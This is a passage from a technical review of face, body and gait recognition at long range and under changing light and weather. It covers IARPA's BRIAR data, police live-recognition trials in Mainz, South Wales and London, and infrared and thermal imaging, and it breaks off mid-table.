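*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) reports Cₙ² values from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴ m^(−2/3) for its outdoor recordings. At the highest value, the blur for green light is about 2 millimetres at 300 metres and 14 millimetres at 1,000 metres. At the lowest, it is negligible at both distances. The blur grows with distance to the power 1.6. A longer lens cannot remove it, because the lens magnifies the blur along with the face. Video helps, since a few frames may be sharp by chance.

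In a NIST test reported by Hom and colleagues, algorithms searched a gallery of 48,000 people for cooperative volunteers filmed through a long lens. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even in high turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Turbulence may not account for the whole drop, because heads also appear smaller in the image as distance increases.

### The BRIAR recordings

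The largest collection of long-distance recordings comes from Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's *BRIAR SlickSheet* (2025) lists counterterrorism, border security and the protection of military forces and infrastructure as intended uses. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) describes the first four collections, which cover 1,760 people. Of these, 587 have only indoor images and serve as additional gallery entries.

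For enrolment, indoor cameras photograph each volunteer's face and whole body from several sides and heights, and film the volunteer walking. The probes are outdoor videos. In a marked 10-by-10-metre square, volunteers stand, walk about, carry boxes and backpacks, or pretend to use a phone. Cameras on the ground, masts, rooftops and drones film them from up to 1,000 metres away and at downward angles of up to 50 degrees. The third collection took place in Tennessee in August and September 2022, and the fourth in January 2023 near Chicago, where the cold and snow damaged several cameras.

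In *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios*, Aykac, Brogan and colleagues (2024) add that at most distances one camera zoomed in on the face while another captured the whole body. Instruments recorded the weather and turbulence every minute. The volunteers wore different clothes for the gallery and the probes, so that a system could not identify them by their clothing. But each volunteer came for only one day, so the data cannot be used to test how changes in hair, weight or health between enrolment and use affect recognition.

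A probe is a clip of 5 to 15 seconds. The organisers sort the clips into two groups. In "face included" clips, the face is visible at some point and the head is at least 20 pixels tall. In "face restricted" clips, the face is hidden, turned away or smaller than that.

The BRIAR clips were filmed at real distances and in real weather, but the behaviour in them is mostly staged. A typical clip shows one volunteer in a known place, and the curators covered any staff in view with black rectangles. A system that searches a street for a wanted person would also have to handle crowds.

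### Putting five systems on one scale

In *From Data to Insights*, Bolme, Aykac and colleagues (2024) used BRIAR to estimate how much each capture condition matters. They ran five experimental systems, each combining face, body and gait, on 9,215 clips of 371 people. The gallery held indoor recordings of the same people and of 487 others. Removing clips without weather records left about 8,200 for each system.

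The five systems score similarity on different scales. For each one, Bolme and colleagues fitted a straight line that converts a score into the FAR at that score:

log₁₀(FAR) = m × score + b.

They fitted m and b at five FARs between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². A converted score of −4 means that one in 10,000 impostor comparisons has a raw score at least as high, so a lower converted score indicates a stronger match.

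A linear mixed model then predicts the converted score of a genuine comparison:

S = baseline + coefficients of the conditions that apply + camera-and-site term + residual.

Each condition has several classes, including a reference class whose coefficient is zero. The camera-and-site term gives each combination of camera model and collection its own upward or downward shift. Without this term, a poor camera placed far away would make distance look more harmful than it is.

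The prediction is an average, so about half of the genuine comparisons should do better than predicted and half worse. With the threshold at the predicted value, the TAR would be about 0.5 and the FAR would be 10^S. A coefficient of +1 therefore means ten times the FAR at a TAR of 0.5.

An installed system's threshold stays fixed, so the effect would look different. Under the model's assumption that harder conditions don't change impostor scores, they increase false rejects without changing the FAR.

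These are the main coefficients in the authors' manuscript, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Condition | Reference class | Coefficient | Interval | FAR multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 60–90 pixels | Over 90 pixels | +0.48 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 3.0 |
| Head 50–60 pixels | Over 90 pixels | +0.52 | 0.41 to 0.62 | 3.3 |
| Head 40–50 pixels | Over 90 pixels | +0.67 | 0.58 to 0.77 | 4.7 |
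| Head 30–40 pixels | Over 90 pixels | +1.32 | 1.22 to 1.43 | 21 |
| Head under 30 pixels | Over 90 pixels | +1.88 | 1.73 to 2.04 | 77 |
| Face restricted | Over 90 pixels | +2.23 | 2.15 to 2.31 | 171 |
| Short range | Close, on the ground | −0.34 | −0.49 to −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Medium range (250–550 m) | Close, on the ground | +0.95 | 0.79 to 1.11 | 8.9 |
| Long range (550–1,000 m) | Close, on the ground | +1.95 | 1.72 to 2.19 | 90 |
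| Close, on a mast | Close, on the ground | +0.21 | 0.11 to 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Drone | Close, on the ground | +1.00 | −0.12 to 2.12 | 10 |
| Camera zoomed to whole body | Zoomed to face | +0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 5.5 |
| Solar load 300–600 W/m² | 0–300 W/m² | −0.20 | −0.27 to −0.13 | 0.63 |
| Solar load 600–900 W/m² | 0–300 W/m² | +0.51 | 0.43 to 0.59 | 3.2 |
| Solar load over 900 W/m² | 0–300 W/m² | +0.87 | 0.79 to 0.94 | 7.4 |
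| Wind 3–6 m/s | 0–3 m/s | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Wind 6–9 m/s | 0–3 m/s | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Wind 9–12 m/s | 0–3 m/s | +0.27 | 0.01 to 0.52 | 1.8 |
| Turbulence | None | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 0–10 °C | Below 0 °C | +0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 10–20 °C | Below 0 °C | +0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 20–30 °C | Below 0 °C | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.18 | 0.46 |
| 30–40 °C | Below 0 °C | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.04 | 0.72 |

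### Head size and range

Bolme and colleagues conclude that resolution and distance predicted accuracy best. The penalty for a smaller head is modest down to about 40 pixels and then rises steeply. Longer range adds a further penalty, even for heads of the same size. If the 1,000 mm lens from the earlier example moves from 500 to 1,000 metres, the head shrinks from 96 to 48 pixels, which adds 0.67 to the base-10 logarithm of the FAR. The change from medium to long range adds another 1.00. Together they multiply the FAR by about 47, and the smaller head accounts for less than half of the logarithmic increase. Turbulence, haze and the difficulty of focusing and steadying a long lens could all contribute to the rest.

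The largest penalties come from combining conditions. The model's baseline is −7.003, an FAR of about one in ten million. For a head under 30 pixels at long range,

S = −7.003 + 1.884 + 1.952 = −3.167,

which is an FAR of one in 1,469. Two changes have made the FAR almost 7,000 times higher at the same TAR. Real cases of this kind are probably worse, because a camera that puts so few pixels on the head has usually zoomed out to the whole body. Adding 0.74 for that gives one in 266.

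The baseline is an extrapolation. Comparing 9,215 clips with everyone else in the gallery gives at most about eight million impostor comparisons per system, too few to measure a rate of one in ten million. The line that converts scores to FARs also has no data below 10⁻⁶. The reference classes combine the most accurate of the five systems with weak sunlight and a temperature below freezing, which is an odd situation. The ratios between conditions are therefore more informative than the baseline.

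Operators fix a threshold, so the coefficients are more useful when converted to TARs. Individual scores scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If that scatter is roughly normal, a threshold with an FAR of 0.001 gives a TAR of about 0.97 under baseline conditions and 0.53 for a small head at long range. Strong sun would lower the first figure by 4 points, to 0.93, and the second by 16 points, to 0.37, although its coefficient is the same in both cases. A test on large, near faces would therefore suggest that sunlight has little effect.

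### Sun, wind and temperature

Solar load is the power of the sunlight reaching each square metre. The largest weather coefficient, +0.87, is for the top class of solar load, over 900 watts per square metre. Bolme and colleagues attribute this to direct sun, which lights a face less evenly than an overcast sky. But scores were slightly better in moderate sunlight than in weak sunlight.

Wind made little difference. Only the strongest class shows a clear loss, and it contains 305 of the 41,119 scores, or about 60 clips.

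The temperature coefficients are modest and show no consistent trend. Scores were worst between 10 and 20 °C and best between 20 and 30 °C, while scores in freezing weather fell in between. Air temperature itself seems unlikely to cause this pattern in images from an ordinary camera. The coefficients more likely reflect seasonal factors such as hats, scarves and the height of the sun. Clips recorded below freezing probably come mostly from the January collection near Chicago, so the coefficient for that class may partly reflect differences between that site and the others.

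The effects of sun and temperature are also hard to separate. A day with strong sun and 25 °C gets +0.87 for the sun and −0.34 for the temperature, a net penalty of +0.53. If strong sun occurred mainly on warm days, the data would determine this total much better than either part.

### Why turbulence had so little effect

Turbulence has a coefficient of +0.06 with an interval that includes zero, although BRIAR's designers expected it to be one of the main obstacles. Bolme and colleagues offer several explanations. The systems combine many frames, so they may average out the distortion or catch a sharp frame. Distance or solar load may already account for the effect in the model, which is plausible because sunlight heats the ground and turbulence does most harm at long range. Measurements were also scarce, since the team had few scintillometers and could place them near only a few cameras.

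The model also treats turbulence as a yes-or-no variable. By the formula given earlier, the blur at 1,000 metres ranges from a fraction of a millimetre to 14 millimetres across the Cₙ² values in BRIAR, and such a variable would average over most of that range. The result is therefore only weak evidence that turbulence is harmless.

Liu and colleagues trained software to undo the effects of turbulence in video and applied it to faces from BRIAR's long-range, elevated and drone cameras. With the best version, the TAR of their face recognition network at an FAR of 0.1 per cent rose from 62.9 to 64.1 per cent. The share of enrolled people the system missed in a search fell from 52.4 to 49.9 per cent. An earlier version, which processed every face, slightly lowered the chance that the right person was among the 20 best candidates. Either turbulence had little effect on recognition in most of these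 clips or the software could not recover the detail that turbulence had destroyed. The test pooled calm and turbulent clips, so the average could hide a larger benefit in the turbulent ones.

### Conditions that change together

In BRIAR, several conditions changed together. Small surveillance cameras work only at close range and large telescope-like cameras only far away, so the camera changed with the distance. Each site also had its own season, ground and camera positions. Statisticians call this confounding, and it means researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the effect belongs to each condition. An ideal experiment would film the same people with the same camera at every distance in every kind of weather.

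The model did not fully solve the problem. Its short-range coefficient is negative, which would mean that people became easier to recognise as they moved farther from the camera. Differences between the cameras are a likelier explanation. Aykac and colleagues note that most of the close-range cameras had a wide view, to cover the whole walking area, and could be at the low end of the resolution needed for faces. The model corrects for head size only in broad classes, so some of the difference between cameras probably ended up in the range coefficient.

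The camera-and-site terms have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a camera and site one standard deviation worse than average raise the FAR roughly twelvefold, which is more than strong sun or medium range does. For an installation, the choice of camera may matter as much as several hundred metres of distance.

The model omits head angle, even though angle depends on distance. A camera 10 metres above a person's head points down at 45 degrees from 10 metres away, but at about 1 degree from 500 metres away. Long-range ground cameras therefore capture faces from almost level, and the easier angle may offset some of the harm from distance.

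The omission also makes the small penalty for mast cameras, +0.21, hard to interpret. Grimmer and colleagues found that errors rose steeply when the head was pitched by more than 30 degrees, but a BRIAR clip lasts several seconds, the person may look up during it, and the systems can also use the body. A clip in which a steep angle hides the face also belongs to the "face restricted" class, so its penalty appears under head size. The drone coefficient is uncertain because it is based on fewer than 200 clips and mixes small drones within 100 metres of the volunteers with larger aircraft flying at up to about 370 metres.

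The confidence intervals in the table are probably too narrow. All five systems scored the same clips, which come from only 371 people, but the model groups scores only by camera and site, as if scores from the same person were independent. The model also adds the coefficients, so it treats strong sun as equally harmful at 5 metres and at 1,000. Bolme and colleagues chose this simple form deliberately and left interactions between conditions for later work.

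### Combining face, body shape and gait

When a face is too small to recognise, body shape and gait may still help. Aykac and colleagues compared these traits across five systems, using video from distant cameras poorly set up for recognition. For most of the systems, the body alone worked better than the face alone, and combining all the traits worked better than either.

Liu and colleagues give detailed figures for a newer system, FarSight, which they developed in the BRIAR programme. FarSight first finds people in a video and follows them from frame to frame. It then restores faces if a classifier predicts that this will help. Three networks compute separate embeddings for the face, gait and body shape, and a final stage merges the three similarity scores. A small network estimates the quality of the face images and turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. The higher the weight, the more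 the merged score depends on the face rather than on gait and body shape.

The test used 1,619 tracks of 424 people from long-range, elevated and drone cameras. The table gives the TAR at an FAR of 0.1 per cent. It also gives the share of enrolled people missed in a search, with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of searches for people outside the gallery return a match.

| Trait | TAR, face included (%) | TAR, face restricted (%) | Missed in search, face included (%) | Missed in search, face restricted (%) |
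|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4 | 30.7 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| Gait | 66.3 | 61.2 | 75.9 | 78.3 |
| Body shape | 55.4 | 47.8 | 83.1 | 86.6 |
| All three | 83.1 | 65.0 | 44.9 | 69.3 |

Without a usable face, the face network's TAR fell by more than half, while gait recognition was hardly affected. Merging the traits added almost 17 points to the best single trait when the face was visible, but only 4 points to gait when the face was restricted. Gait can therefore substitute for a missing face, but the combination is strongest when the face is visible.

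Here too, whether gait or the face works better depends on the measure. With the face visible, gait placed the right person among the 20 best candidates in 93.2 per cent of searches, compared with 80.0 per cent for the face network. But in a search with a threshold, gait missed 75.9 per cent of enrolled people and the face network 57.1 per cent. Gait would therefore be more useful to an analyst who looks through 20 candidates, while an automatic alarm would do better with the face. Even with all three traits, the alarm would miss 45 per cent of enrolled people whose faces were visible.

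These systems are improving quickly. The first version of FarSight reached a TAR of 48.7 per cent, and the new version reached 83.1 per cent on the same test. Bolme and colleagues measured systems from before this improvement, so their coefficients may overstate or understate each condition's effect on current systems.

In a separate comparison by NIST, each person had a single frontal photograph in the gallery. FarSight missed 32 per cent of enrolled people, against 53 and 66 per cent for two commercial face recognition systems and 54 per cent for the other team remaining in BRIAR. Part of this lead may come from FarSight's training on recordings of 3,194 other people from BRIAR and its partner teams, many made with the same methods and at the same sites as the test recordings. The test is therefore much better evidence of how well FarSight recognises new people than of how well it would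 work at a new site.

### GaitFace, an open alternative

Few researchers can check these results on the full BRIAR data, because access requires approval from the US government sponsor and an ethics review. *GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller public dataset modelled on a border crossing. Seventy volunteers enrolled by filming their own faces indoors with a phone. They then walked a set path outdoors in sun, cloud, wind or rain, up to 100 metres from cameras on the ground and on the third floor of a building. They came twice, several weeks apart.

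GaitFace includes a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of image resolution. At a set point along the path, volunteers stopped and looked towards the third floor, where one camera had a long zoom lens and another had an ordinary lens. The distance, the air and the people were the same for both. The zoom lens produced faces of about 210 by 250 pixels, with 55 pixels between the eyes, while the ordinary lens produced faces of 18 by 22 pixels, with 4 between the eyes.

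Komaty and colleagues tested four face recognition networks without training them on the new data. With three enrolment pictures per person and a threshold set for an FAR of 1 per cent on another dataset, the networks rejected between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the genuine zoomed probes at 100 metres. Without the zoom lens, their EERs at that distance were between 36.7 and 43.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

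The ranking of the networks also changed, with LVFace, the largest, performing best with the zoom and worst without it. Komaty and colleagues suggest that large networks rely more on fine detail, which the small faces lack, but they did not test this. Compression may also explain part of the gap, because the zoomed pictures were uncompressed photographs and the others were video frames. The low error rates are imprecise because the test included only 70 people. By the 3/n rule, even if none of them had failed, up to about 4 per cent of people could still have trouble.

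With the ground-floor camera, the best networks reached a TAR of about 80 per cent at 100 metres without zoom by combining 40 video frames with ten enrolment pictures, apparently much better than from the third floor. However, the actual FAR may have been far above the intended 1 per cent, because the threshold again came from the other dataset, whose pictures are much clearer. The third-floor EERs, which do not depend on a borrowed threshold, are also a reason for caution. The viewing angle is unlikely to explain the difference between the two floors, because a camera 10 metres up points down by only about 6 degrees at 100 metres.

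In another part of the test, people walked from 100 metres away to within 3 metres of the ground camera. Genuine scores rose steadily as they approached, and all four networks were nearly perfect at the closest range. With a stricter threshold, people had to come closer before the networks recognised them. Recognition is therefore much easier at a gate, where it can be delayed until the traveller is near, than at 100 metres.

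Gait recognition did poorly in GaitFace, where the best of four networks ranked the right person first among 70 people in 27 per cent of searches from the third floor and 29 per cent from the ground. A network from the same line of research as FarSight's gait component reached at most 11 per cent. Unlike the BRIAR test, GaitFace enrols one walking sequence per person and compares recordings made weeks apart and from different directions. The GaitFace networks had also never trained on recordings from that site, whereas FarSight had trained on BRIAR. Gait's large contribution in BRIAR may therefore depend on training data that a new installation would not have.

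## Lighting at a railway station and in live police tests

Strong sunlight had the largest weather coefficient in the BRIAR analysis, although a camera in full sun has plenty of light. The direction of light matters as well as the amount. For a matt surface, the brightness of a point in an image is roughly proportional to

ρ × (A + S × cos θ),

where ρ is the skin's reflectance, the share of light it sends back. A is the diffuse light that arrives from all around, S is the strength of direct light from a lamp or the sun, and θ is the angle between the direct light and a line perpendicular to the skin. Where the skin faces away from the source, or a hat brim blocks it, only the diffuse light remains.

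A new light can therefore change a picture more than a new person does. Suppose that two people have faces of the same shape but skin reflectances of 0.4 and 0.5, and that their cheeks slope 45 degrees away from the forehead on each side. With A = 0.2 and S = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Part of the face | Person 1, lamp in front | Person 2, lamp in front | Person 1, lamp 45° to one side |
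|---|---|---|---|
| Cheek nearer the moved lamp | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Forehead | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Cheek farther from it | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Moving the lamp darkens the far cheek by 0.28, more than twice the largest difference between the two people. Software can correct a uniform change by rescaling the brightness of the whole picture, but that doesn't work here because one cheek became brighter and the other darker. Recognition networks do better than this comparison suggests, because training under many kinds of light helps them learn features that change less. Hard shadows are still a problem because they add sharp edges unrelated to the shape of the face and leave little detail in the dark area.

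Backlight darkens a face in the picture because a camera uses one exposure for the whole scene. If a doorway behind a person is 50 times brighter than the face, and the camera exposes for the doorway, the face occupies only the lowest 2 per cent of the sensor's range. In an overexposed picture, pixels that have reached their maximum value cannot record more light, so a forehead and a cheek can turn the same white, and later processing cannot recover the difference between them.

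In dim scenes, the number of photons (packets of light) limits image quality. A pixel that collects N photons on average has a random variation of about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. That ratio is 100 for 10,000 photons but only 10 for 100 photons. If the light falls a hundredfold, a camera can amplify the signal, but this also amplifies the noise. It can instead lengthen the exposure from 1/500 to 1/5 of a second, but a person walking across the view would then move 28 centimetres during the exposure instead of 3 millimetres. Opening the lens wider lets in more light without either problem but narrows the range of distances in focus.

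### The trial at Mainz central station

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), tested face recognition at Mainz central station from October 2006 to the end of January 2007 to see whether cameras could find wanted people in a crowd. Two hundred commuters volunteered. Three systems searched for them among the other passengers, according to Schneier on Security's *Face Recognition Test Results* (2007). RFID Journal's *Germany's BKA Uses RFID to Test Criminal-ID Software* (2006) describes the BKA's use of radio tags in the trial. Such tags can record when a volunteer passes independently of the cameras, and a record of that kind is needed to count the people a camera misses.

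The European Crime Prevention Network's summary of the results, *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, reports an achievable recognition rate of over 60 per cent at an FAR of 0.1 per cent. Schneier on Security gives 60 per cent at best and 30 per cent on average, depending on light and other factors, but does not specify whether the average is over systems, conditions or both. Neither account gives separate rates for day and night, so neither shows how much accuracy the systems lost in the dark.

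The Bundeskriminalamt (BKA) nevertheless concluded that automatic recognition in crowds was possible only if external conditions, particularly lighting, were appropriate. EUCPN also names lighting and quick movements as considerable influences. These two factors are related because a camera that lengthens its exposure in poor light will blur anyone moving quickly.

According to EUCPN, an FAR of 0.1 per cent would have meant about 23 false alarms a day, which implies about 23,000 passers-by a day. If one wanted person passed each day, a system with a 60 per cent recognition rate would find that person on about three days out of five, and would raise about 23 false alarms every day. EUCPN concludes that a human must make the final decision, and adds that within a minute a person may be too far away to find again.

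The BKA publicly called the technology unfit for deployment, according to a report by the news site Heise quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *German Biometric Trials* (2007). The German weekly Jungle World found the final report milder than the verdict of the BKA's president. It also reported that the manufacturers blamed the difficult conditions, and that there was talk of lenses less sensitive to the strongly varying light. Such lenses may well have helped, but the trial tested complete systems, including the cameras, so a lens's poor performance in changing light is part of the system's performance.

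Recognition software has improved so much since 2007 that these rates are now only of historical interest. The trial's design is still worth copying because the cameras recorded the same people at one site as the light changed. A commuter who passed the cameras in Mainz at 5:30 every evening would have done so in daylight when the trial began in early October and in darkness by December.

Testing the same people by day and by night removes much of the variation between faces from the comparison. Suppose that individual recognition rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that people's day and night rates have a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference between the average day and night rates is then about 1.3 points with the same 200 people in both conditions, and 2.0 points with 200 different people in each. Reducing the error to 1.3 points with different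 people would take about 500 per condition.

The design does not fully separate the effect of light from other factors, because people also wear scarves and hats in winter, and evening crowds may move differently from morning ones. A repeat would need to record the light each time someone passed the camera and compare people in similar clothing. Its results would still come from one station, with its own windows and lamps, and from volunteers with no reason to hide. FIfF (2017), an association of German computer professionals, made this last point about a later trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, arguing that wanted people can avoid recognition by wearing sunglasses or a cap, or by looking down at a phone.

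### South Wales by day and after dark

British police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing street cameras with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts an officer to possible matches. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covers the force's deployments from May 2017 to March 2018. The Cardiff University researchers watched officers use the system at football and rugby matches, a boxing match and concerts, in conditions from bright sun to darkness.

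NEC, the supplier, said its software overcame challenges including poor lighting. Davies and colleagues saw that bright sun harmed identification by washing out faces or making people squint. As daylight faded, the cameras raised their sensitivity and the pictures became noisier, which made faces harder to detect and analyse, and after dark the software stopped recognising them.

At the boxing match in October 2017, the police ran an old and a new NEC algorithm on the same camera feeds. As the light faded, the new algorithm still detected most of the faces in view, while the old one detected none. The shared feeds make this good evidence that better software can extend the hours in which a camera is useful. But once daylight had gone, the new algorithm also failed to detect faces. A TAR calculated only from completed comparisons does not count these failures to acquire.

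Davies and colleagues give no recognition rates by light level, and their figures for whole events do not isolate the effect of lighting. At the Champions League football final in June 2017, operators confirmed 3 per cent of 2,632 alerts as correct. At three rugby matches in early 2018, they confirmed 46 per cent of 48 alerts. Between these events, the police changed the algorithm, the threshold and the quality of the watchlist photographs. The percentages also cover only alerts, and nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

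A small trial in March 2018 did have a known set of targets. Seven volunteers enrolled their photographs and made more than 90 walks past the cameras, at different speeds and with various accessories. The system recognised them on 76 per cent of walks. Excluding the slow walks straight towards the camera raises the figure to 81 per cent, but an unexpectedly large number of misses is a poor reason to exclude them. A cap pulled low could cast enough shadow to make the face unreadable. Davies and colleagues called the result a very rudimentary indication of accuracy. They did not test low light or weather, but recommended doing so.

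The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Facial recognition software, more accurate, but fair?* cited the system's failure in the dark as a reason to doubt its practical usefulness. Computer Weekly reports a different objection by the researchers Yeung and Li, that the Cardiff team could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, which better performance in the dark would not resolve.

### Five sunny days in 2022

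The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran a much larger test for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Mansfield (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that 405 volunteers mixed with the crowds at five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a volunteer's barcode after each walk past the cameras to record every chance the system had to recognise a volunteer. NPL later replayed the saved video through a newer version of NEC's software, using a watchlist of about 178,000 police photographs plus pictures of the volunteers.

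The software recognised volunteers on 89 per cent of about 4,000 passes. For a watchlist of 10,000 pictures, Mansfield estimates one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by who are not on it. But all five test days were bright and sunny. He says the weather varied too little for him to analyse its effects, and he does not break down the results by light.

The 89 per cent is therefore a rate for sunny days, and applying it to a winter evening requires separate evidence. Suppose 40 per cent of passes at a future site happen after dark and the sunny-day rate applies to the rest. The overall recognition rate could then be anywhere from 53 per cent, if the system fails completely in the dark, to 93 per cent, if it never fails there. The observations in South Wales suggest that the rate would have been towards the low end with 2018 equipment. Mansfield's data do not narrow the range for newer cameras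 and software.

Recognition rates for the five deployments ranged from 83 to 94 per cent. Crowding explains at least part of this variation, although Mansfield calls it environmental. Across all deployments, the rate was 91 per cent in thinner crowds and 85 per cent in denser ones, probably because people hid one another from the camera. The lowest rate came from the most crowded day, in Oxford Street. Most of the youngest volunteers, who were police cadets, also attended that day, and shorter people are more easily hidden. Volunteers took part over only one or two days, so the people changed along with the place and the crowd. The Mainz design avoided this problem.

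The highest rate, 94 per cent in Cardiff, was reached only after NPL reran video with looser face detection settings, which an officer in the street could not have done. The temperature there had reached 33 °C and the cameras malfunctioned, so the team put up a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in the new video were smaller and less frontal, and recognition was significantly worse until the rerun. Using looser settings for the London videos also raised the overall rate from 85 to 89 per cent, with slightly more false alerts.

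Results for still pictures show how much it helps when a photographer controls the shot. In the same study, staff photographed the volunteers with police mobile phones, indoors and outdoors, and took another picture if one was out of focus or the eyes were closed. The software ranked the right person first in every search of the 178,400 watchlist pictures. Even so, lighting caused five of the 1,143 phone pictures to score below the highest impostor score, four because of reflections in glasses and one because the sun cast dark shadows in the eye sockets. An officer who sees such a problem can take a better picture, but a camera above a pavement can record a person only for the few seconds they take to pass.

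### The same videos in 2025 and 2026

Later official tests have not added any new lighting conditions. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the 2022 dataset to evaluate Cognitec's software for searching stored police photographs, and used it again in a companion evaluation of Idemia's software (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). Searching stored photographs is a different task from recognising people as they walk past.

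The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a live recognition system, again using the sunny videos from 2022. Corsight's software recognised volunteers on 89 per cent of passes, with an estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000. This recognition rate ranged from 84 to 93 per cent depending on place and date, but the key findings do not break it down by light level.

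The two suppliers' products processed the same videos but had difficulty with different days. On the Oxford Street video of 7 July, NEC's software recognised 90 per cent of passes and Corsight's 84 per cent, its lowest rate. On the Piccadilly Circus video of 28 July, NEC's recognised 89 per cent and Corsight's 93 per cent, its highest. Both processed footage with the same light and crowd, so the difficulty of a scene depends partly on the software and its settings. A test of one supplier's product at dusk would therefore be little help in predicting how another's would perform.

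Mansfield suggests studying poor image quality by degrading the stored videos in a controlled way. This could add the noise of a dark scene with little extra work, but it could not easily reproduce the glare of headlights or the shadows under a street lamp. Testers would have to film at night to capture those.

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, argue more broadly against relying on official tests. A system may work well in an airport but not on a rainy street, they say, and standard benchmarks miss conditions such as dappled light. They acknowledge that NPL tests algorithms in live settings, and their specific criticism of its data is that it under-represents 12- to 18-year-olds and includes no younger children. They do not measure the effect of light. Mansfield's own description of the weather is the strongest evidence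 against generalising from NPL's tests to other lighting.

Canmetin and colleagues also cite an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's earlier trials, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. That result is compatible with a recognition rate of 89 per cent, because the review counted correct results among all matches, while the recognition rate is measured among people on the watchlist who passed the cameras. When very few passers-by are on the watchlist, most matches can be false even if the system recognises nearly everyone it should.

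### Infrared lamps and thermal cameras

Constant artificial light can reduce the effect of changing ambient light. Near-infrared lamps, usually with a wavelength of 850 or 940 nanometres, illuminate a face without dazzling the person, and ordinary silicon sensors can detect their light. A lamp beside the lens lights the face from the front, so the shadows it casts are mostly hidden from the camera. A filter that passes only the lamp's wavelengths removes most of the light from windows and street lamps. Firing the lamp in short pulses allows a short exposure, which reduces motion blur.

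A system that uses an infrared lamp depends on the lamp's range. The light that reaches a face falls with the square of the distance, so a person at 10 metres receives a hundredth of what a person at 1 metre receives. An infrared lamp therefore suits a phone or a passport gate better than a station hall. Raising the power helps, but eye safety limits how much power an operator can use.

Sunlight also contains near-infrared light. Through a filter 50 nanometres wide around 850 nanometres, full sun delivers about 45 watts per square metre. A lamp that emits 10 watts in a beam 30 degrees wide delivers about 2 watts per square metre at 5 metres, so the shadows would still come mainly from the sun. Concentrating the lamp's power in pulses reduces the difference. Using 940 nanometres also reduces it, because water vapour in the air absorbs part of the sunlight at that wavelength, although silicon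 sensors are less sensitive there.

The system also has to match infrared pictures against a gallery of ordinary photographs. Skin pigment absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, so freckles fade and differences in skin tone shrink. This creates a distribution shift for a network trained on colour photographs, though probably a smaller one than thermal images do, because near-infrared pictures still show reflected light and much of the face's fine texture. A door-entry system with known users can avoid the problem by enrolling them with the same infrared camera, but the police cannot do that for a watchlist of custody photographs.

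A thermal camera needs no lamp, and darkness, backlight and visible shadows have almost no direct effect on its picture. However, ordinary glass blocks most of the heat radiation from the skin, so spectacles appear as opaque patches over the eyes. Thermal images are also much harder to match to ordinary photographs, as the VTF900 results show. They depend on the temperature of the skin, which changes with the surrounding air.

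## Air temperature and thermal face images

A thermal camera forms its picture from infrared radiation, most of which the face itself emits. At a skin temperature of 32 °C, the emission peaks at about 9.5 micrometres. Ghiass, Arandjelović and colleagues (2014) explain in *Infrared Face Recognition* that a face gives off most of its heat in the long-wave band (8 to 15 micrometres) and a significant amount in the mid-wave band (3 to 8 micrometres). It emits almost nothing at shorter wavelengths.

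Some of the radiation comes from elsewhere. Skin reflects a little heat from walls, lamps and sky, and the air absorbs part of the signal and adds radiation of its own. A standard formula for the radiation that reaches the camera is

W = τ ε W(skin) + τ (1 − ε) W(surroundings) + (1 − τ) W(air),

where each W on the right is what a perfect emitter at that temperature would give off. The emissivity ε is the share of this ideal that skin achieves, and τ is the share of radiation that gets through the air. At a few metres τ is close to 1 in the bands that cameras use. Anghelone, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Visible*, note that the air absorbs too strongly between 5 and 8 micrometres for imaging, and that mid-wave pictures contain reflected as well as emitted radiation.

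For long-wave cameras, reflection is a minor problem. If skin at 34 °C has an emissivity of 0.98 and its surroundings cool from 20 °C to −10 °C, the loss of reflected heat would make the skin look about half a degree colder. The same change can cool the skin itself by several degrees, and some parts of the face cool much more than others.

### Why a face cools unevenly

Skin settles at the temperature where the heat it receives from the blood equals the heat it loses to its surroundings. In a simple model with air and surroundings at the same temperature,

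w (T_blood − T_skin) = h (T_skin − T_air),

where w is the rate at which blood supplies heat and h is the rate of heat loss. Solving for the skin temperature gives

T_skin = T_blood − s (T_blood − T_air), with s = h ÷ (w + h).

The value s is the number of degrees by which the skin cools when the air cools by one degree. It is small where the blood supply is rich. With blood at 37 °C and invented values of s, a drop in air temperature from 28 to 18 °C has these effects:

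| Part of the face | s | Skin in air at 28 °C | Skin in air at 18 °C | Change | Change left after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner corner of the eye | 0.10 | 36.1 | 35.1 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
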